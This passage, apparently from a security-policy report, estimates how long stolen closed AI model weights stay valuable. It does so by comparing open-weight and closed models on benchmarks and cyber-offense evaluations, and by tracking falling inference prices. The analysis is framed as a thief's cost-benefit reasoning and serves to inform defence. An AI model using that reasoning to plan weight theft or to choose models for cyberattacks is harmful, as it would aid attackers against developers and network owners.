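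Mozilla estimated that open and closed models would both be good enough for tasks of under eight hours, and that neither would be for tasks of more than twelve. By that estimate, stealing the closed model would help only with tasks of eight to twelve hours. The range is rough, because a time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and a better model will also be more reliable on shorter tasks.

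Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue against using one set of benchmarks for every year, because each benchmark is made to separate the models of its own time. They divided the history of language models into three eras and made a composite score for each. The score for the current era covers tasks such as software engineering and web research. On this score, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. Epoch's September scores also put Kimi K2.6 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but they put GLM-5.2 about a point below GPT-5.2, well within the margin of error.

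Estimates for Kimi K3 disagree more. Raschka found it 95 days behind at release, and matching on Epoch's September scores gives 133 days. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite, it scored higher than Claude Fable 5, released only 37 days earlier. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because developers can train their models on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and partly because Anthropic had built better software around Fable 5, which a thief would not benefit from.

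### A forecast that came due on 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, the Intelligence Index (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

The lag did not reach zero. Raschka put it at 93 days for 3 December, though on a different index. On the Intelligence Index itself, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points. Six weeks earlier, Franzen had reported that Kimi scored above one leading closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on the same index, which is easier than catching up with whichever model is best.

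Dborin hadn't taken the trend line very seriously. He repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, and the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Raschka's 93 days is about three months, which is closer to the flat average than to the trend line. One day's reading isn't enough to establish that the flat average is right, because the same method gave 64 days on 4 November, and the difference is only the time that had passed since Kimi's release.

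The 18 benchmarks help explain why the forecast failed. Much of the improvement on the Intelligence Index had come from coding, where open-weight models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. The coding lag now has little room left to fall, so it can't keep pulling the average down at the same rate. The early part of the trend may also be unreliable. yaroslavvb warns that the index relies on today's hard benchmarks, on which models from 2023 score so low that their order is mostly noise. Raschka's figures for the lag at release, which use the index designed for comparisons over time, don't fall steadily: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

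For a thief with one purpose, the lag on that kind of work therefore matters more than the lag on any general index. Mozilla's comparison of Kimi K3 with the leading closed models shows how uneven the gap can be. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional office work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 63 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. By then, a thief would have gained almost nothing by stealing a closed model for command-line work, but might still have found one worth stealing to write professional reports.

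Most of these results come from tests that developers can see and prepare for. Epoch AI cites some evidence that open-weight developers prepare for them more aggressively, which would make the true gap larger than its index shows. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

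## Lags measured on unpublished tests and in cyber capability

The 17-benchmark analysis used eight private benchmarks, whose questions developers are not supposed to see, and nine public ones. On each benchmark, the researchers set thresholds roughly 5 percentage points apart. They measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds. DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same ones on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later.

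The analysis contains about 110 of these gaps. The recent ones are eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones. In both groups, the gap was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. The groups share no benchmarks, so one badly chosen test can't explain the growth in both.

Each gap measures L in the payoff formula, and it can be longer than the lag of the open-weight model that closes it. For example, Kimi K2.5 wasn't ten months behind the frontier, but it appears in the data with a ten-month gap because it was the first open-weight model to cross some old thresholds.

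The researchers list several reasons for caution, and most of them would make the private gap look too long:

- People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions. Those companies sometimes run open-weight models slightly wrongly, which lowers the scores.
- The first model to cross a threshold has often been lucky. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, so the closed side gets more chances at a lucky early crossing.
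- Some private benchmarks have leaked a little. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI sends its questions through closed developers' APIs. Both leaks could have helped closed models.

The public figures also have problems. Developers reported about 70 per cent of the scores on GSM8K, an old test of school mathematics, for their own models. Few benchmarks of either kind test every model, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the first model recorded as crossing a threshold was really the first. The researchers overruled it where they thought it was too strict.

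The researchers nevertheless suspect, though they call it speculation, that the gap in real work is longer than even the private benchmarks show. They reason that closed developers have more paying customers and more varied data, and may care less about benchmark scores.

### Looking back and looking forward

Suppose a closed model reaches a new level of capability in January and an open-weight model first matches it in September. The backward-looking lag in September is eight months, because the best open-weight model is then as capable as the best closed model was eight months earlier. The forward-looking lag in January is also eight months, but nobody could know that until September. The forward-looking lag on any date equals the backward-looking lag on the day open-weight models match the best closed model from that date.

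Someone deciding whether to steal a model needs the forward-looking lag but can measure only the backward-looking one. The difference is small if the lag changes slowly. If the backward-looking lag is eight months and grows by one month every ten months, the forward-looking lag is 8 / (1 − 0.1), or 8.9 months. If it shrinks at the same rate, the forward-looking lag is 8 / (1 + 0.1), or 7.3 months. A sudden jump by closed models can cause a much larger error, because past lags don't show how hard the new level will be to reach.

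The two views also differ in the date at which they plot each gap. The 17-benchmark analysis uses the open-weight model's release date. Using the closed model's release date would always make the lag seem to have fallen recently, even if it hadn't. Among thresholds that closed models crossed three months ago, for example, the only gaps that have ended are shorter than three months, and the longer ones are still running.

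### Eight months behind or two

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar difference when it tested a single model, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own set of benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

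CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. The nine benchmarks cover cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, are held-out tests, meaning that their questions are unpublished. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles that only a few outside organisations may have seen.

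To get one capability score per model, CAISI used a simple form of item response theory, the examiners' method that Epoch AI's index resembles. CAISI's equation is like Epoch AI's without the slope:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of a single task, whereas Epoch AI estimates one difficulty for a whole benchmark. CAISI also gives the five fields equal weight, so three mathematics benchmarks together count as much as one cyber benchmark.

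CAISI reports capability in points, and each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, then one of the leading closed models, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

In CAISI's data, the leading American models had tended to be about eight months ahead of the leading Chinese ones, so the lag on this set was not limited to one release.

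CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a shorter lag. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. The model was about six months behind overall, with capability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and four months behind in cyber capability, where it was similar to Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

The table combines scores from the two evaluations, in per cent.

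| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | Unpublished | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
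| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |

For a thief who wanted a model to rewrite software, PortBench would be more relevant than the last three rows, which on their own would suggest that there was little left to steal. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was no better than V4 Pro had been two months earlier. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

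The lag was already uneven in 2025. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, the open-weight model scored 93 per cent on one mathematics benchmark, compared with 92 for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, it scored 40 per cent, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5.

CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters for its capability tests so that refusals would not lower their scores. Ordinary customers get the models with the filters on, so the scores reflect what a thief would have more closely than what a customer can buy.

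### Cyber lags through the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AISI, the British institute, reported that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer four-month and seven-month figures come from different kinds of test.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range from problems a data analyst with no security training could solve to a few that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

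The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from beginning to end without help. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the full 32-step attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model when it was released. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks, compared with five months on short tasks.

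AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and couldn't determine why a model stalled. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. But a thief may want a stolen model for long attacks, in which case the four-month figure would be too short.

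Both figures measure the time taken to catch up with models from before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model, was better than GLM-5.2 at both attacking a network and building exploits (working attacks that use a software flaw), but far behind the best closed models at both. Moonshot announced it on 16 July, with weights to follow by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the announcement. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench,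 which tests how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into an exploit, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.

### What an average can hide

ExploitBench contains 41 flaws from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns some points for making the program crash, more for gaining some control over its memory, and full marks for an exploit that lets an attacker run any code they like.

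The leading closed models achieved the most severe outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Kimi's 32 per cent score came entirely from credit for the earlier stages.

The zero is unlikely to be just bad luck. If the 41 flaws were a random sample, a model that could succeed on more than about 7 per cent of such flaws would succeed at least once 95 per cent of the time. The closed models' rate was 49 per cent.

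An index converts Kimi K3's 32 per cent into a capability score, and the score into a number of months. For a thief who needs the most severe outcome, Kimi K3 was no substitute for a closed model, though "a few months behind" might suggest a model that does the same job slightly less well. The relevant L for that thief is the time until some open-weight model achieves the outcome reliably, which can't be worked out from the average lag.

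An average score can also understate what a model can do. Kimi K3 stopped at step 17 of The Last Ones on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If that rate is accurate, someone who could try ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. However, ten attempts is a very small sample, and the simulated network has no defenders to notice the failures. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, an advantage that matters much more on a network where an attacker might not get a second attempt.

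### Epoch's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) builds a separate index for cyber in much the same way as Epoch's general one. The index combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits. The benchmarks include AISI's short tasks and ranges as well as ExploitBench, so the results partly overlap with the ones above.

On this index, closed models had improved along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

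Epoch returned to the index in October 2026, after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Releases from January to September 2025 | Internal evaluations | 6–10 months |
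| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Long attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Combined cyber score | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months |

The last rows don't prove that open-weight models fell behind again between June and October. GLM-5.3 is better than GLM-5.2, and Epoch's index uses a different mix of tests. The closed frontier had also jumped in April, and a model that has almost reached the new level still counts as matching only the frontier from before the jump.

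### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. The case is useful for measuring this lag because everyone else had to wait for another developer to produce a model as good.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that freely available models had closed the gap by June. This was premature for building exploits. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. Uren's claim is easier to defend for finding flaws. Epoch AI cites work by AISLE, a start-up, in which even small open-weight models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. The maintainers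 of curl, which is heavily checked software, got only one minor flaw from Mythos Preview, apparently because earlier AI tools had left little to find.

GLM-5.3 is the strongest candidate for a match with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of testing with selected security partners. That puts the release of the weights at about 28 August, 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

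Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, slightly more than the 83.8 per cent of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). That comparison is not very informative, because Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. The 54.4 per cent that Z.ai reported on ExploitBench is more informative. It is close to the 57 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview and well above the 41 per cent for GPT-5.5.

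Z.ai and CAISI ran ExploitBench separately, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but the two sets of tests don't seem wildly different. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had more than doubled its predecessor's score, so GLM-5.2 must have scored below 27.2 per cent in Z.ai's tests. CAISI reported scores of 21 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞 reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits to be more than double its predecessor's (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

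Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) agreed in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview had arrived. They wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Their judgement carries weight because they know Mythos Preview well. But Anthropic had a reason to stress the danger of a competitor's open-weight model, just as Z.ai had a reason to advertise the model's strength.

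Tests of longer attacks were less favourable to GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it trailed the leading closed models. On an Irregular benchmark of such scenarios, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29 per cent of its runs. If the 13 scenarios are the same ones, GLM-5.3's success rate can't be higher than 3/13, or 23 per cent. It is probably much lower, because that figure assumes the model succeeded in every run of the three scenarios it completed.

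In another trial, Ament, Edelman and Barry found that GLM-5.3 could compromise all six Firefox releases they tested but not Chrome (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). They don't consider this strong evidence that the model couldn't compromise Chrome with better instructions.

Barry's figure of six to seven months is consistent with either answer. If the lag is counted back from the release of the weights, it starts in late January or February, well before Mythos Preview was announced. If it is counted back from the publication of the result in mid-October, it starts between mid-March and mid-April, a period that just includes the announcement.

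GLM-5.3 appears to have come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits after a little under five months, but not to have matched it at long attacks. A thief who took Mythos Preview on 7 April and needed two months to set it up would have had under three months to use it before a near-equivalent for exploit-building was freely available. The advantage in long attacks lasted longer, though Kimi K3.1 Pro may have shortened it when its weights came out in November, since Ament and colleagues thought Moonshot's early benchmark results suggested a stronger cyber model than GLM-5.3.

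The five-month catch-up was much faster than past trends implied. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the closed models' trend, and open-weight models had been four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber. In April, adding those figures would have given an expected catch-up time of 11 to 14 months. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, helps explain the speed. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from further training after the expensive first stage. Z.ai also said that cyber ability had developed faster than it expected. The value of a stolen cyber model can therefore fall sharply within two months, without anyone training a new model from scratch.

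Closed models also kept improving. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range in every completed run. AISI had built that range with stronger security and no deliberate way in. By then, Mythos Preview would have been out of date for an attacker who needed to stay ahead of well-equipped defenders, regardless of what open-weight models could do.

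### Why public and unpublished tests disagree

Epoch AI's general index put the lag at four months in May 2026. CAISI had found eight months a few weeks earlier, and the private benchmarks in the 17-benchmark analysis gave eight to ten. The most common explanation for the difference is that open-weight models do better on public tests because their developers train them on very similar tasks or fail to remove the test questions from the training data. The 17-benchmark researchers think both are happening.

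CAISI's two software benchmarks seem to support them. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points behind on the unpublished PortBench. But GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6, another closed model, also widened, from 2 points on SWE-Bench Verified to 18 on PortBench. The public benchmark may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones, in which case it would understate the lag even if nobody had trained for it.

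The choice of tasks also affects the measured lag. V4 Pro scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, so a large gap can appear even on a public benchmark. DeepSeek had left that benchmark out of its report. In the 17-benchmark analysis, reasoning tests showed the longest lag of any category, but all three were private, so the longer lag could come from the subject, the secrecy of the questions, or both.

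A benchmark on an unusual subject offers a partial check, since developers have presumably had less reason to train for it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes a test of whether models can reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on it in September 2026. That lag is closer to the private results than to the general index, but this is only one test, and open-weight models may be weak at vision for other reasons.

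Test conditions explain less of the disagreement than they might seem to. Bad hosting could have inflated the private lags in the 17-benchmark analysis, but CAISI still found an eight-month lag when it ran V4 Pro on its own rented chips and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was working properly. Smaller choices do affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks without the instructions that Z.ai recommends. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models it tested because it didn't make the special effort to get the best out of them that a determined thief, or a determined user of a free model, would make.

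The evidence for deliberate or accidental training to the test is therefore suggestive, while CAISI's scores clearly show the effect of task choice. The practical result for a thief is similar in either case, because few of the jobs a stolen model might do resemble a public benchmark. Six to eight months is therefore a safer estimate of the general lag in mid-2026 than four. Four months may be right for jobs that do resemble the public tests, such as some routine programming.

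One source of error affects both kinds of test. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article on how Chinese developers keep up, argues that American companies often spend months testing a model before they release it, and Chinese developers use those months to keep improving their benchmark scores. The lag between public releases is then shorter than the lag between the models the companies actually have. The head start in the payoff formula includes those months of testing.

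## How falling prices reduce the value of owning weights

Many thieves could pay for access to a model instead of stealing one. A customer pays the market price, while a thief pays for the chips and electricity that run the copy. Let p be the market price of a unit of work, c the thief's own cost of producing it, and q the number of units the thief needs each month. The work is worth the same either way, so its value cancels out of the payoff formula and leaves

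S(t) − A(t) − C(t) = (p − c) × q

Stealing the weights saves money only while the price of access is higher than the thief's cost of running the model, and the difference may be small even before prices fall. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI's gross margin on GPT-5 was about 30 per cent. If so, a thief who could run the model as cheaply as OpenAI would save about 30 cents on each dollar of access, and a 30 per cent price cut would eliminate the saving.

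Open-weight models push prices down towards the cost of computing. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) expect these models to sell for little more than the cost of the chips they run on, because any company with chips can offer them. Once an equally good open-weight model is on sale, the thief is in the same position as any other hosting company, and is usually small and inefficient.

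Prices in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) show how abruptly owning weights can lose its value. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 launched at $0.55, 96 per cent less. R1 matched o1-preview on several test thresholds after 4.3 months, so someone who stole o1-preview on release day to avoid OpenAI's price would have lost nearly all of the saving by then. Du argues that reasoning can't be inherently expensive if a company can sell it profitably at $0.55, which assumes DeepSeek was making a profit. If a developer sells below cost to win customers, even a thief who runs the model just as efficiently pays more than a customer does.

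### What it costs to run a copy

A thief who rents chips pays for them by the hour, so running the stolen weights is a recurring expense, like paid access. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a paper on the cost of using language models in companies, calculates the cost per token of self-hosting as the hourly rent of all the chips divided by the number of tokens they produce in an hour. The number of chips needed depends on the size of the model. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

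Buying chips takes longer to pay off. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2, stored at one byte per weight, needs 16 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which cost about $240,000. They would produce 800 tokens a second, or about 507 million a month if run eight hours a day for 22 days. At that rate, a thief would recover the $240,000 in six months only if the tokens would otherwise have cost about $79 per million. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable, according to *commodifying thinking*, an essay on the economics of AI. Running the chips day and night would lower the break-even price to about $19. The thief could resell the chips afterwards, but a frontier model might need more chips.

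Rented chips cost the same whether they are busy or idle, so a thief with little work to do pays a lot per token. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) compares the cost of hosting Mixtral, an older open-weight model, with the prices of closed models. At five requests a second, hosting cost $3.16 per million tokens, less than any of the closed models. But below about 1.5 to 2 requests a second, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were cheaper, even though both are much better than Mixtral. At 1.5 requests a second, a thief would make about 130,000 requests a day, far more than one project is likely to need.

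Developers' discounts would raise that threshold. Developers charge about half price for work that can wait, and roughly a tenth of the normal price for cached input, which is input the system has recently processed and stored.

Few organisations have idle chips on which they could run a stolen model at little extra cost. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeded supply. Even a government with its own data centre would have to give up other uses of its chips to run a stolen model.

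### The price of a fixed level of performance

How long a thief's saving lasts depends on how quickly p falls for work of the same quality. Gundlach and colleagues measured this using archived prices from Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to October 2025, and Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. They multiplied the two to get the cost of running the whole benchmark. They used the lowest price any provider offered and treated each later price change for the same model as a new data point.

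They then fitted this equation to the results for each benchmark:

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

t is time, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price changes for models with the same score. If t is in years and the logarithms are natural, a tenfold yearly fall in price gives β₂ of about −2.3.

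Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This main estimate excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. That suits the case of theft, because a thief considering paid access would also look for the cheapest model that can do the task. When the researchers included every model, the fall was almost half as large.

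The evidence is strongest for GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science, with 138 prices from 93 models. SWE-bench Verified, the software test, had 21 prices from 19 models, and its margin of error is so wide that prices may not have fallen at all. The results are therefore less reliable for programming, one of the more likely commercial uses of a stolen model.

A yearly factor can be converted into a half-life, the time a price takes to halve:

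half-life in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly factor)

A fivefold yearly fall gives a half-life of about 5.2 months, and a tenfold fall gives about 3.6 months.

These half-lives describe the market price, and the thief's saving shrinks faster. Suppose access costs $10 and running the copy costs $4, so the thief saves $6. When the price halves to $5, the saving drops to $1. If the thief's own cost stays the same, the saving ends after

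half-life × log₂(p / c)

With OpenAI's supposed 30 per cent margin, p / c is 1 / 0.7, and the saving would last only 1.9 to 2.7 months. OpenAI's margin on paid API access may be higher than its margin on GPT-5 as a whole, which would make the saving last longer.

Prices fell much faster for better models. In the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores, they fell 31-fold a year, halving about every 2.4 months. In the lowest band, they fell 1.7-fold a year, halving in nearly 16 months. A newly stolen frontier model would start in the top band, where the saving from owning the weights disappears fastest.

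Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of technical progress on prices from that of competition. They looked only at open-weight models, because competition already keeps those prices near cost, and adjusted for the falling price of hardware. Prices still fell about threefold per year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Prices of closed models fell slightly faster than those of open-weight models. Among models scoring 40 to 60 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, closed-model prices dropped suddenly, probably because of competition, while open-weight prices did not.

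### Why earlier estimates reached 900-fold

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. It tracked the price per million tokens of the cheapest model that reached each of several scores on six benchmarks.

The top of that range, a nearly 900-fold fall per year, is extrapolated from a trend line through only four models in seven months. It tracks the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, which in Epoch's table fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 that December, when Microsoft released the small model Phi 4. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell much more slowly, from $2 in March 2023 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 9-fold a year. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

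Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimate is lower than Epoch's. First, they counted the tokens needed for the whole benchmark, whereas Epoch compared prices per token. Reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive to use because they need so many tokens. Second, their data began in April 2024, after the new industry's first large price cuts. Third, they included almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

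Epoch AI later moved towards their view. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimated that prices were falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It said that Epoch's earlier figures neglected reasoning models and were probably unusually vulnerable to distortion by models trained on the benchmark questions.

The article also gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27 per cent. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The cost of reaching it fell roughly threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, each token must have become nearly three times as expensive. A thief who tracked only the price per token would have wrongly concluded that paying for access to a model was becoming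 a worse deal.

The newest estimate is higher again. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The longer report behind the article, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the trend from 2023.

As in the earlier results for top-scoring models, prices fell fastest for new abilities. The price of a given level of performance was falling 75-fold a year when a model first reached it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for something no competitor offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down. A thief would avoid that extra charge only while it lasts.

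In the most striking example, the price of scoring 75 per cent on GPQA-Diamond fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents a question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series in January 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. At the average rate in the same data, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold over 18 months.

All these estimates could exaggerate the fall in the price of real work. Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks. It also expected the price decline to slow eventually, since a model can probably shrink only so far before it loses general ability. For a thief who needs a model for difficult, unusual work, stolen weights may therefore keep their value longer than the benchmarks imply.

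### Why list prices fall more slowly

Developers' list prices have fallen much less. Du divided models into three tiers by price and found that list prices halved in 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and 1.55 years in the middle one. Prices for flagships, which cost over $5 per million input tokens, showed no clear decline. The fitted half-life was 3.59 years, but time explained only 3 per cent of the variation in price.

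This result is partly due to how Du defined the tiers. If a model that once cost $30 becomes available for $2, it no longer counts as a flagship, and an expensive new model takes its place. Even for cheap models, the trend explained only 19 per cent of the variation, so the half-life of 1.10 years is a rough average.

Flagship prices also stay high because developers improve the product instead of cutting the price. A customer who always buys the best model pays about as much as before for a better model, but one who wants only last year's ability can switch to a smaller new model and pay far less. A thief's ageing copy has last year's ability, so the relevant price is the one for that fixed level of performance, not the flagship list price.

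*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses list prices and a capability score built from benchmark results to calculate price indices for January 2025 to July 2026. One index followed each model's own price and fell by 7 per cent a year. Another estimated the price of a fixed level of capability and fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The average list price of the models on sale rose, so the whole fall came from new models that offered more capability for about the same money.

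Even a fall of 40 per cent a year is only 1.7-fold, far less than the 13-fold fall in Epoch's research. One reason for the gap is that Zhu averages prices across the whole market, including models that buyers seeking the lowest price would not choose. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a high capability threshold, and its price still fell only about 2.3-fold a year.

The number of tokens used probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. A newer model may reach the same score with a shorter answer or less reasoning, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath, and an index of prices per token doesn't include that saving. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but had only one set of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and couldn't tell whether the price had risen or fallen. The 40 per cent figure also depends on which benchmarks make up the capability score. Removing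 six that showed possible signs of contamination lowered the figure to about 29 per cent.

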